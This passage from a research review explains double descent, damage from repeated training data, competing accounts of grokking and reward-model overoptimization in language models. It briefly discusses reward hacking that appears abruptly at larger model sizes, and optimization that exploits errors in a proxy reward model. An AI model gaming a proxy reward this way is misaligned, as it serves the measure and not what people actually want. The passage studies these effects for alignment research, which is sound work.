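The table shows a peak in risk but no advantage to building a large model. At γ = 10 the risk is 1.01, slightly worse than the risk of always predicting zero, which is r² = 1. Large models still do worse when the signal is stronger. With r² = 5, the lowest risk above the threshold is about 3.5, near γ = 1.8, while a model with γ = 0.1 has a risk of 0.11. In this version, even the smallest model contains all the features that matter, so a larger one just has more coefficients to estimate.

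Hastie and colleagues show that larger models can do better if the features are changed. In one variant, the model lacks some of the features that determine the output, and adding parameters supplies more of them. The lowest risk can then lie above the interpolation threshold, although risk rises again if γ, the ratio of parameters to samples, becomes very large.

The other variant is closer to what people see in neural networks. The output depends on a small number d of hidden variables, and each of the p features is a noisy measurement of them. Adding features averages out the noise, so the hidden variables stand out from it by a factor of p/d. With 20 hidden variables, that factor is 20 for 400 features and 200 for 4,000. For natural choices of the other settings, the risk keeps falling as the model grows past the threshold, and is lowest for an infinitely large model. The model never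 learns a feature here. It benefits from size because the data are assumed to be many measurements of a few hidden variables.

This variant is also an example of benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and loses little accuracy on new data. The simple formula explains part of this. At γ = 100 the noise term is only about 1 percent of σ², because the noise is spread thinly over many coefficients. With isotropic features this doesn't help, because the model also misses 99 percent of the signal. Overfitting becomes benign when the signal lies in a few strong directions, which the model still learns, and the noise goes into the many weak ones. Hastie and colleagues credit two 2020 papers, one by Kobak and colleagues and one by Bartlett and colleagues, with showing that fitting the data exactly can be optimal or nearly so when the signal and the features line up suitably.

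### Removing or moving the peak

A well-chosen penalty removes the peak, as the last column of the table shows. Hastie and colleagues prove that the best ridge penalty beats the unpenalized method at every γ when the features are isotropic. If the model also lacks some relevant features, the penalized method can do best near γ = 1, where the unpenalized one does worst. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out examples, works equally well in the limit and doesn't require knowing r² or σ². Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect. The peak is therefore a property of a method that fits its data exactly, and most practitioners don't use such a method near the threshold.

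Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, question whether double descent contradicts traditional statistics. They reanalyze well-known examples outside deep learning and argue that the horizontal axis combines two different ways of adding parameters. The original decision-tree experiment, for example, added leaves to a single tree until it fit every example, then added more trees and averaged them. Error follows an ordinary curve as leaves are added, and it falls throughout as trees are added. The second descent begins where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees.

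Linear regression makes the same switch automatically. Once p exceeds n, the smallest solution is the same as a regression with n coefficients on n directions computed from the inputs alone. Adding features improves those directions but doesn't increase the number of coefficients being fit. Curth and colleagues could move the peak, or create several, by choosing when to switch. When they replaced the parameter count with a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs, the curves returned to the traditional shape.

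This criticism doesn't invalidate the risk formula, but it changes how to interpret it. A larger γ means more parameters but not necessarily a more complex fitted model, so the second descent doesn't show that complexity is harmless. Curth and colleagues did not test deep networks.

### Thirty years of results

The December 2019 LessWrong post *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* credits the discovery to Mikhail Belkin and colleagues. They named the pattern, but the peak in error had been found about three decades earlier. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), Vallet and colleagues found it in 1989 in experiments with linear classifiers. A year later Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings, that the error falls as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1. In 2000 Robert Duin published similar curves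 for real data. Some of this early work also found methods with no peak, including the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest gap.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, added training time. In their linear model, a student network learns from the noisy outputs of a teacher network. After training for a time t, the noise contributes

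(σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²

to the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ, in suitable units of time. Directions with small eigenvalues do the most damage in the end, but they are also the slowest to learn. Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, and training for longer makes the peak near γ = 1 higher. Advani and Saxe then trained nonlinear networks in simulations and found the same pattern. Long training did the most harm when a network's size matched the amount of data, and either a smaller or a larger network reduced it.

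In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed that the double descent curve was general. They trained a random-feature model on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. With 10,000 features, the model could not classify new digits at all, but with many more it outperformed the best model with fewer than 10,000. The error of a network with one trained hidden layer also peaked, when the number of parameters equaled the number of examples times the number of classes. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, that peak is at 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Hastie and colleagues posted the first version of their analysis in March 2019, and Mei and Montanari calculated the full curve for the random-feature model later that year.

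### Deep networks

Researchers had already seen hints of the peak in deep networks, but the broadest test came in December 2019, when Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues published *Deep Double Descent*. They trained families of convolutional networks and ResNet18s on the image collections CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, and of small transformers on translation. Within each family, the networks differed only in width. The ResNets trained for 4,000 passes through the data, with no early stopping and no explicit penalty on the weights. Test error peaked around the width at which a network could just fit its training set.

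Label noise made the peak much clearer. Nakkiran and colleagues gave up to 20 percent of the training images a random wrong label. When ResNets were trained on CIFAR10 with correct labels, their test error only plateaued near the threshold, but the plateau grew into a peak as the noise increased. This agrees with the linear formula, where the height of the peak is proportional to σ². ResNets on CIFAR100 and the translation models peaked even without added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that any mismatch between the model and the data can have the same effect as noise, and they regard added noise as a stand-in for a harder task.

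The pattern also appeared during a single training run. With noisy labels, the test error of a large ResNet fell, rose as the network began to fit the last training examples, and then fell again. For a medium-sized ResNet that could barely fit its data, the error fell and rose but didn't fall again, so it was better to stop training early. The translation models' test error peaked as model size increased, but not as training time increased.

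Nakkiran and colleagues defined effective model complexity to describe both kinds of peak together. It is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They conjecture that test error peaks when this number is close to the actual number of examples. Training for longer raises effective model complexity, while noisier labels or randomly altered copies of the images lower it, and the peak moved accordingly. In one experiment, transformers of some sizes did worse when trained on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000. The conjecture is informal and doesn't specify how wide the range around the threshold is, and the only way to find the threshold is to train the network.

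Early stopping usually eliminated the peak. The exception was ResNets on CIFAR100 with correct labels, where test error still peaked at an intermediate model size even when training stopped at the best moment.

### Training on data seen once

Language models have usually trained in conditions far from these. Developers of large models have traditionally shown them most of their text only once, and Advani and Saxe point out that overtraining in their sense is then impossible. Every new example is a fresh sample of the task, so a training step that reduces the expected error on it reduces the error on new data as well. (Catastrophic overtraining is a different effect, which appears after fine-tuning.)

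The ratio of parameters to data is also far from the threshold. A common rule for using compute efficiently is about 20 training tokens per parameter. If each token counts as one example, γ is 0.05, and many models train on far more tokens per parameter. Belkin and colleagues made a similar point about images. ImageNet has about a million pictures in a thousand classes, so a network may need a billion parameters to fit it exactly, and they thought traditional statistics was a better description of networks smaller than that.

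*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and suggests that regularization, such as early stopping, may be the reason. Larger language models do better, but their test loss falls smoothly with size, without a peak. Their success is therefore not an example of the second descent, and alignment researchers are mistaken if they expect frontier models to generalize well because these models are "past the peak".

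### Repeated data

The assumption that models see text only once is becoming less accurate. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues write in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) that developers have used up the high-quality public text and now have to train on some of it several times. Even carefully filtered collections contain duplicates.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found a peak under these conditions. They trained language models with up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90 percent of the tokens were unique and 10 percent came from a small set of text that was repeated many times. The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repetitions, while repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set a great many times did little harm. In the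 worst case for a model with 800 million parameters, a set 0.1 percent the size of the training data was repeated about 100 times, and the model performed barely better than one with 340 million parameters.

They explain this as a trade. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of roughly 2.0 per token, one half that size has a loss of 2.2, and memorized text has a loss of zero. Memorizing the repeated 10 percent at the cost of half the model's capacity gives an average training loss of

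0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly better than 2.0. Training therefore favors memorizing, even though the model gets worse on new text. A tiny set takes up little capacity, and the model cannot memorize a large set that it sees only twice. In agreement with this, the damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. When 90 percent of the tokens were repeats, the test loss fell, rose and fell again within a single run, as it had in the image networks.

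The average loss understated the harm to some abilities. With 3 percent repeated data, the worst number of repetitions reduced a model's effective size by at most 15 percent on ordinary text, but by up to a factor of three on a test of copying a passage from its context. Hernandez and colleagues traced part of the harm to induction heads, pairs of attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. For example, after "Pot" in a paragraph about the Potters, a one-layer model trained on unique text gave the correct ending a probability above 97 percent, while one trained on repeated text gave it less than 4 percent.

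In 2023, Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic studied memorization in the tiny networks from the work on superposition. The networks stored individual examples when trained on few of them, and stored the underlying features when trained on many. Test loss peaked in the transition between the two. Individual examples and features could also compete for space inside a language model, but these networks were far too small to establish that they do.

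### Worst-case repetition and model size

Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment but increased the number of training tokens with model size, which is closer to current practice. Their models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and repeats again made up 10 percent of the tokens. The loss peaked at 1 to 4 percent above that of a model trained without repeats. Small improvements in loss take a lot of compute, so at the peak, the largest model did only as well as one trained on unique text with two-thirds of the compute.

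The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repetitions of 50,000 tokens, and the largest with about 155 repetitions of 4.5 million tokens. The most harmful number of repetitions fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. This trend reaches a single repetition at around 60 billion parameters and is meaningless beyond that, so Chudnovsky and colleagues don't treat it as an exact forecast for very large models. Hernandez and colleagues had extrapolated more boldly that showing text just twice could significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They noted that this assumed only 100 billion training tokens and that the real harm would probably be smaller.

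To explain the peak, Chudnovsky and colleagues returned to linear regression. In their version the learner sees only m of the features that determine the output, so the unseen features act as noise. It trains on n unique examples and on d further examples that each appear r times. Repeating an example r times multiplies its weight in the fit by r. But all the copies contain the same noise, which cannot average out, so the variance from that noise grows with r². The expected test error is

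‖β‖² [1 + tr((Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹(Cᵤ + r²C_d)(Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹)],

where β holds the coefficients of the unseen features, Cᵤ and C_d are the sums of products of the seen features over the unique and the repeated examples, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.

Suppose that m = 100 and that the training set has 900 unique examples and room for 100 more. A rough calculation, which ignores random variation in the inputs, gives these values for the second term in the brackets:

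| How the last 100 places are filled | Extra error |
|---|---|
| 100 new examples | 0.10 |
| 20 examples, 5 times each | 0.12 |
| 10 examples, 10 times each | 0.13 |
| 1 example, 100 times | 0.12 |

More repetition makes each repeated example more harmful, but it also means fewer distinct examples are repeated, so they distort fewer directions. The harm is therefore greatest at an intermediate amount of repetition, as it is in the language models. In simulations of the regression, the size of the most harmful repeated set also grew with m, which corresponds to model size. The regression has no attention heads or layers, so this kind of peak can occur without them. This doesn't show that the language models peak for the same reason, and Chudnovsky and colleagues call the regression an analogue.

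Repeating a whole dataset a few times seems to be much safer. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which about four passes over the same data were nearly as good as training on new data. With more passes, the gap widens. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models that saw each token once, then used it to predict the loss of models trained for several passes, as if every repeated token were new. The actual loss was higher than predicted. The excess grew faster than the number of repetitions and was greater for larger models and smaller datasets. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about dataset size in linear regression.

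The finding about larger models fits the rising side of the peak in test error, where extra parameters make it easier to memorize the data. Adding parameters cures overfitting only past that peak.

### Grades

The peak gets the grade "predicted" for image classifiers and small translation models that are trained until they fit their data. Opper's proof and the analysis by Advani and Saxe came before the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, and the linear theory also implied that noise would raise the peak. But the physicists of 1990 were not trying to forecast how deep networks would behave, and the match is qualitative. Nobody used the formula to calculate the height of the peak in a ResNet, and Nakkiran and colleagues located the threshold by observing when the training error reached zero.

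The benefit of size gets the label "explained afterwards" because practitioners already knew that larger networks tended to do better when Hastie and colleagues set out to reproduce that kind of behavior. They succeeded by assuming that the features measure a few hidden variables. Anyone who had relied on the version with isotropic features would have concluded that small models are best. The result therefore depends on an assumption about data that theorists chose knowing which result they wanted.

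The theorems are untested for the pre-training of frontier models. These models have mostly trained far from the interpolation threshold, where the theory implies no peak in test error, and the smooth curves in scaling studies could have many other explanations. For language models with up to about a billion parameters, the damage from repeated data is "explained afterwards", because the regression that reproduces it came four years after the experiments.

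## Grokking, from modular arithmetic to pretraining

In grokking, a network gets nearly all its training examples right, stays close to chance on new ones for a long time, and then improves until it gets nearly all of those right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking* after seeing it in small transformers learning arithmetic tables.

Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 3 divided by 2 is 50 because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The network had about 400,000 parameters and trained on half of the division table, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol that gave no hint of its size. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The delay was longer with smaller training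 sets, but with larger ones the two accuracies rose together.

Grokking worried alignment researchers because a model's behavior might change suddenly after a long period of low training loss and unchanged test results. A safety test during that period would be weak evidence of how the finished model would behave. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of reward hacking, which had appeared abruptly in earlier experiments when researchers made a model as little as 30 percent larger. Nanda's team looked for a measurement that would change before the behavior did.

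### Gradual progress behind the jump

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, and adds numbers by adding their angles. Its score for a possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)),

each with a different frequency w. All five terms reach their maximum when c is the right answer, and they partly cancel for other values of c.

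Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they tested how much earlier snapshots of the network relied on them. Removing these frequencies from the output should do little harm to a network that has only memorized its examples, but a lot of harm to one that uses the circular algorithm. The network memorized for the first 1,400 passes through the data. Removing the frequencies then did more and more damage until about pass 9,400, although training and test losses stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only in the last stage, which ended around pass 14,000, as the network lost its memorized answers. The general algorithm had therefore been developing for thousands of passes before test accuracy showed it.

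This helps explain sudden changes in behavior, but it doesn't yet give researchers advance warning of them. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they needed the finished network to find out which frequencies to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

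### A delay in linear regression

Theorists have proposed several explanations for grokking, all of them after the first experiments. In the simplest, the delay needs no hidden layer and no change of algorithm. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a linear student that learns to imitate a linear teacher. Let Dᵢ be the student's remaining error along direction i, and let νᵢ be how much the training inputs vary along it. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so

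training loss = Σᵢ νᵢDᵢ² and test loss = Σᵢ Dᵢ².

As in Advani and Saxe's linear model, each Dᵢ shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to νᵢ, so the errors that barely raise the training loss also take the longest to correct.

Suppose there are two directions, with ν = 1 and ν = 0.01, and the student starts with an error of 1 in each. In suitable units of time, the errors are e^(−t) and e^(−0.01t). Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001 and normally distributed inputs, the results are:

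| Time | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2 | 3% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.14 | 61% | 7% |
| 185 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 96% | 16% |
| 300 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 415 | 0.0000025 | 0.00025 | 100% | 96% |

Once the student has learned the first direction, the test loss is always 100 times the training loss, and both fall at the same steady rate. Test accuracy lags training accuracy by 230 units of time only because the test loss reaches the threshold later. The way the student learns does not change when test accuracy rises, which is why Levi and colleagues call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy".

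They also derived the length of the delay for random inputs. If γ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples, and γ is below 1, the smallest ν is about (1 − √γ)². For a strict threshold and a learning rate η, the delay in training steps is approximately

ln(1/(1 − √γ)) / (2η(1 − √γ)²).

At η = 0.01, this is about 140 steps for γ = 0.25 and about 11,500 steps for γ = 0.81, where the smallest ν is 0.01, as in the example. The delay grows without limit as γ approaches 1, where the double descent peak lies.

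The linear model can't fully explain what happened in the arithmetic networks. The linear student's test loss falls from the start, but the test loss in the division experiment rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell. Nanda and colleagues also saw their network replace one way of solving the task with another. Still, the linear model shows that a late jump in accuracy doesn't prove that a network has switched from memorizing to understanding.

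The delay also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are closely related to kernel regression. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs in ridge regression with more parameters than examples. In such a model, the data don't determine the weights in some directions. Only weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can remove the initial weights in those directions, and it does so slowly. Xu and colleagues gave what they believe are the first rigorous bounds on the delay in terms of the training settings, and found that the bounds also captured the behavior of nonlinear networks. Suitable settings could eliminate the delay.

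### From lazy to rich training

A second explanation is that the network first fits its training data with nearly fixed features (lazy training) and only later learns better ones (rich training). Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, demonstrate this with a two-layer network whose inputs have D dimensions. The correct output depends on the square of the input's position along one direction β:

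y = ½(β·x)².

While training is lazy, the network amounts to kernel regression with a kernel that strongly favors linear functions. Like other kernel methods on single-index tasks, it needs far more data than a network that learns features, here on the order of D² examples instead of D. With D = 100 dimensions, a dataset of 1,000 examples lies between the two, ignoring constants. The network can fit these examples with its initial features, but it does badly on new ones until its hidden weights turn toward β.

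Kumar and colleagues conclude that grokking can arise under three conditions. The network's initial features must be poorly suited to the task. The dataset must be large enough for the network to generalize, but not so large that training and test loss fall together. The network must also start out lazy. They tested the last condition by multiplying the network's output by a constant. Larger constants make training lazier, and they lengthened the delay. Small enough constants removed it. The same adjustment made grokking gradually vanish in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. These experiments measured the loss directly, so the choice of an accuracy threshold can't explain the results.

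The lazy-to-rich account can also explain an earlier result. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic, by controlling the size of the weights. This fits the account because large initial weights are another way to make training lazy.

Theorists have since proved parts of this account. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that, in several settings with large initial weights and small weight decay, early training leads to a solution that overfits, and weight decay later moves the network to one that generalizes. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which the network quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly toward the rich one while continuing to fit its data. The 2023 proofs assume particular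 starting weights and a particular form of regularization, so they don't rule out other causes of grokking.

### Competing solutions

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) explains grokking using a concept from physics, the first-order phase transition, which is an abrupt change such as the freezing of water. The memorizing and generalizing solutions are like two valleys in a landscape. Their depths change smoothly as conditions such as the strength of regularization change, but which one is deeper switches all at once. A small change in conditions can therefore have a large effect on what the network learns.

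The theory also allows mixed phases in which both solutions are present, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues measured. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses the theory to interpret sudden changes in small language models. The paper acknowledges that the theory covers only simplified two-layer networks and algorithmic tasks, so its application to language models remains an analogy.

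Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, also describe two competing solutions, but they derived predictions nobody had tested. They treat weight decay as a ridge penalty on all the network's weights. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its training loss by making its output scores larger, which normally takes larger weights. Training therefore favors whichever circuit produces large scores from small weights, a property Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

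A memorizing circuit has to store each example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows. A circuit that computes the general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Suppose, for illustration, that memorizing requires one unit of weight per 100 examples and the rule requires 20 units. The two are equally efficient at 2,000 examples. With more data than that, the rule is more efficient and eventually replaces memorization. If the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes, the result is grokking.

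Varma and colleagues tested four consequences, mainly on addition modulo 113:

- Memorizing should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the general rule should not. They measured this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, with networks that used the general algorithm. Both parts held.
- A network that has already generalized should return to memorizing if it continues training on too few examples. They called this ungrokking. After training networks on the whole table, they continued on subsets of different sizes, and below a critical size test accuracy fell from near-perfect to almost zero.
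- The accuracy that remains after ungrokking should not depend on the strength of weight decay, because the break-even point doesn't. The curves for different strengths almost perfectly overlapped.
- Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of both circuits and reach only middling test accuracy. At least 6 of 200 training runs clearly did so. The theory permitted this result but did not require it.

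Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks lost a skill when researchers only removed examples from the training data. The theory implied that this would happen, with a sharp boundary between dataset sizes that preserve the skill and those that don't.

The main weakness of Varma and colleagues' explanation is its reliance on weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step division experiment, and Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without it in networks whose weights grew throughout training. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect.

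### Numerical errors

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason why weight decay is so often necessary. The larger scores that Varma and colleagues describe lower the training loss without changing the network's answers. In the networks Prieto and colleagues examined, most of each update soon went into scaling up the scores. This scaling delays generalization and can eventually stop learning, because computers store numbers with limited precision.

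The network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum. If the right answer's score is 30 higher than the others, each wrong answer adds only e^(−30), or about 10^(−13), to the sum for every 1 the right answer adds. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number that small to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the part of the gradient that comes from the right answer disappears. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the scores small.

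Prieto and colleagues tested the diagnosis with two changes to training. One replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance then generalized without weight decay, even as their weights grew. The other removed the part of each update that only scales the weights, and the delay disappeared. One transformer reached perfect test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps.

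These results complicate both the lazy-to-rich account and circuit efficiency. Prieto and colleagues agree that lazy training explains an important part of the delay, but argue that numerical errors can trap a network in the lazy stage. They also show that generalization does not require shrinking weights. Their experiments used only small tasks, including one with 200 handwritten digits.

Researchers had not settled on a single cause of grokking by 2026. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) described the length of the delay as an unresolved question in March. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) says that similar learning curves can have different causes. If so, each account may be right about some networks, and we could not tell from a language model's learning curve which one applies.

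### Does it happen in pretraining?

Grokking in its original form is unlikely to appear in pretraining. Most language models see most of their text about once, and Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because training and test loss then coincide. Varma and colleagues expect the sharp transition to depend on having just two groups of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. A language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably develop at widely different speeds.

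Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless looked for grokking in ten pretraining snapshots of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each snapshot to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

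When the study matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had leveled off. The lag was longer for texts that the model learned later, and the study found no moment at which the whole model grokked. During the lag, the model used increasingly similar subnetworks for related texts, which resembles the hidden progress in modular addition.

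This is grokking only in a loose sense. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can level off before the model has ever seen it, so "memorized" here may mean that the model already predicts such text well. They also grouped test questions by when the model started answering them consistently, so some of the jump in each group's accuracy comes from the grouping. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the pattern comes from pretraining alone, and that Li and colleagues' study lacks the held-out examples that the original definition requires.

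Muckatira and colleagues attempted such a comparison with models of 35 to 130 million parameters. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the model had to assign the grammatical one a higher probability. The researchers separated items whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80 percent accuracy on items with phrases from the training text before they did on the others. Random divisions of the same items seldom produced such long lags. A sixth kind of rule showed no lag, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

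This supports grokking less than it supports the claim that language models handle familiar phrases before they apply a rule more widely, because the models never fit a fixed training set and then stalled. The phrases in the training text may also contain more common words, which would make them easier to learn early, and random divisions don't control for that. The 80 percent threshold is a problem here, as it was in the linear example, because two steadily improving curves will cross it at different times.

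The reverse change, in which a model loses a rule it has learned, may worry alignment researchers most. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text, and it learned a simple rule and then lost it. After "Sue cried because", the model should predict "she". It did so on 94 percent of test items by step 925 but on almost none by step 3,500, although the training data had not changed and the loss curve did not show the reversal. The higher overall frequency of "he" in web text had overridden the rule.

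Despite the name, this differs from the effect that Varma and colleagues predicted, which requires a smaller dataset. Whether the model kept the rule depended largely on how often the text supported it. Li and Sreedhar could destroy the rule by replacing supporting examples with contrary ones, but adding supporting examples to the web text did not restore it. Before looking at the counts, they registered a theory of the critical frequency, and both of its predictions about how rules would rank failed. In Pythia, a family of public models, the loss of the rule was greatest in the smallest model and had disappeared at 410 million parameters. A behavior seen halfway through training may therefore be missing from the finished model, but these experiments give no reason to expect this loss in a frontier system.

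### Grades

| Account | Small networks | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in linear estimators | Explained afterwards | Untested |
| Lazy to rich training | Explained afterwards | Untested |
| First-order phase transition | Explained afterwards | Untested |
| Circuit efficiency | Predicted | Untested |

The circuit efficiency theory gets the label "predicted" for ungrokking, since grokking itself was already known. The match is qualitative because the theory implies that a critical dataset size exists but doesn't give its value. This theory also relies less on a theorem than the other accounts do. Its toy model contains two ready-made lookup tables, one for memorizing and one for generalizing, and Varma and colleagues use it only to show that their assumptions are sufficient for grokking. They derived the predictions by reasoning informally about how each circuit's efficiency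 changes with the amount of data.

The lazy-to-rich account comes close to the same grade, since rescaling the output changed the delay as the theory implied. But Liu and colleagues had already shown that the size of the weights could create or remove grokking, so the newer theory mostly explained a known way of controlling grokking. The work of Prieto and colleagues has no grade because it is an experimental diagnosis, not a result about a simplified model.

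No one has tested any of the four accounts on large language models. The absence of model-wide grokking in OLMoE is what Kumar and colleagues and Varma and colleagues would expect, but an average over thousands of different skills would look smooth under almost any theory. Training that repeats a small dataset many times, as some fine-tuning does, would be a fairer test.

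## Reward overoptimization and the independent-noise model

Developers often train language models by asking people to choose between pairs of answers, training a reward model to predict those choices, and then optimizing the language model to score well with the reward model. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the gold reward is a score that represents what people really want. Overoptimization happens when a developer optimizes the proxy reward so far that the gold reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

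The two common ways to optimize a proxy reward are reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Best-of-n draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far either method moves the model's outputs from the original ones. It is the average of log(P/Q) over the new outputs, where P and Q are an output's probabilities after and before optimization. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

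### Why independent noise never lowers the gold reward

The simplest theory treats the proxy reward as the gold reward X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with X. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero and have variances σ² and τ². An answer with proxy reward c and gold reward x must have an error of c − x, so among answers with proxy reward c, the frequency of each x is proportional to

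exp(−x²/2σ²) · exp(−(c − x)²/2τ²).

This is another bell curve in x. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where x/σ² = (c − x)/τ². Solving for x gives

E[X | X + Z = c] = c · σ²/(σ² + τ²).

Each extra unit of proxy reward therefore brings an average of Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) units of gold reward, or half a unit if both variances are 1. In that case, the best of 10 answers by proxy reward has an average proxy reward of 2.2 and an average gold reward of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. As the number of answers grows, average gold reward falls further behind proxy reward but never declines.

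*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this result and an approximate version for small, bounded errors. It also measures what happens when the proxy is a real reward model.

### A test with an artificial judge

Measuring overoptimization takes more human judgments than researchers can usually afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its scores as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 against each proxy.

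The gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the original model's gold reward is set to zero, the curves closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The coefficient β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could be optimized further before the curve turned down.

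Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to data rather than deriving them from a theory, but the best-of-n formula passed a demanding test of extrapolation. They chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold reward accurately.

One of the paper's examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, and the gold reward recovered to 0.55. The smooth curve therefore appears only in averages over many questions.

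Independent normal noise can't produce a falling curve, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors violate the model's assumptions or some other mechanism is responsible. They mainly suspect that optimization pushes answers outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy omits something that matters.

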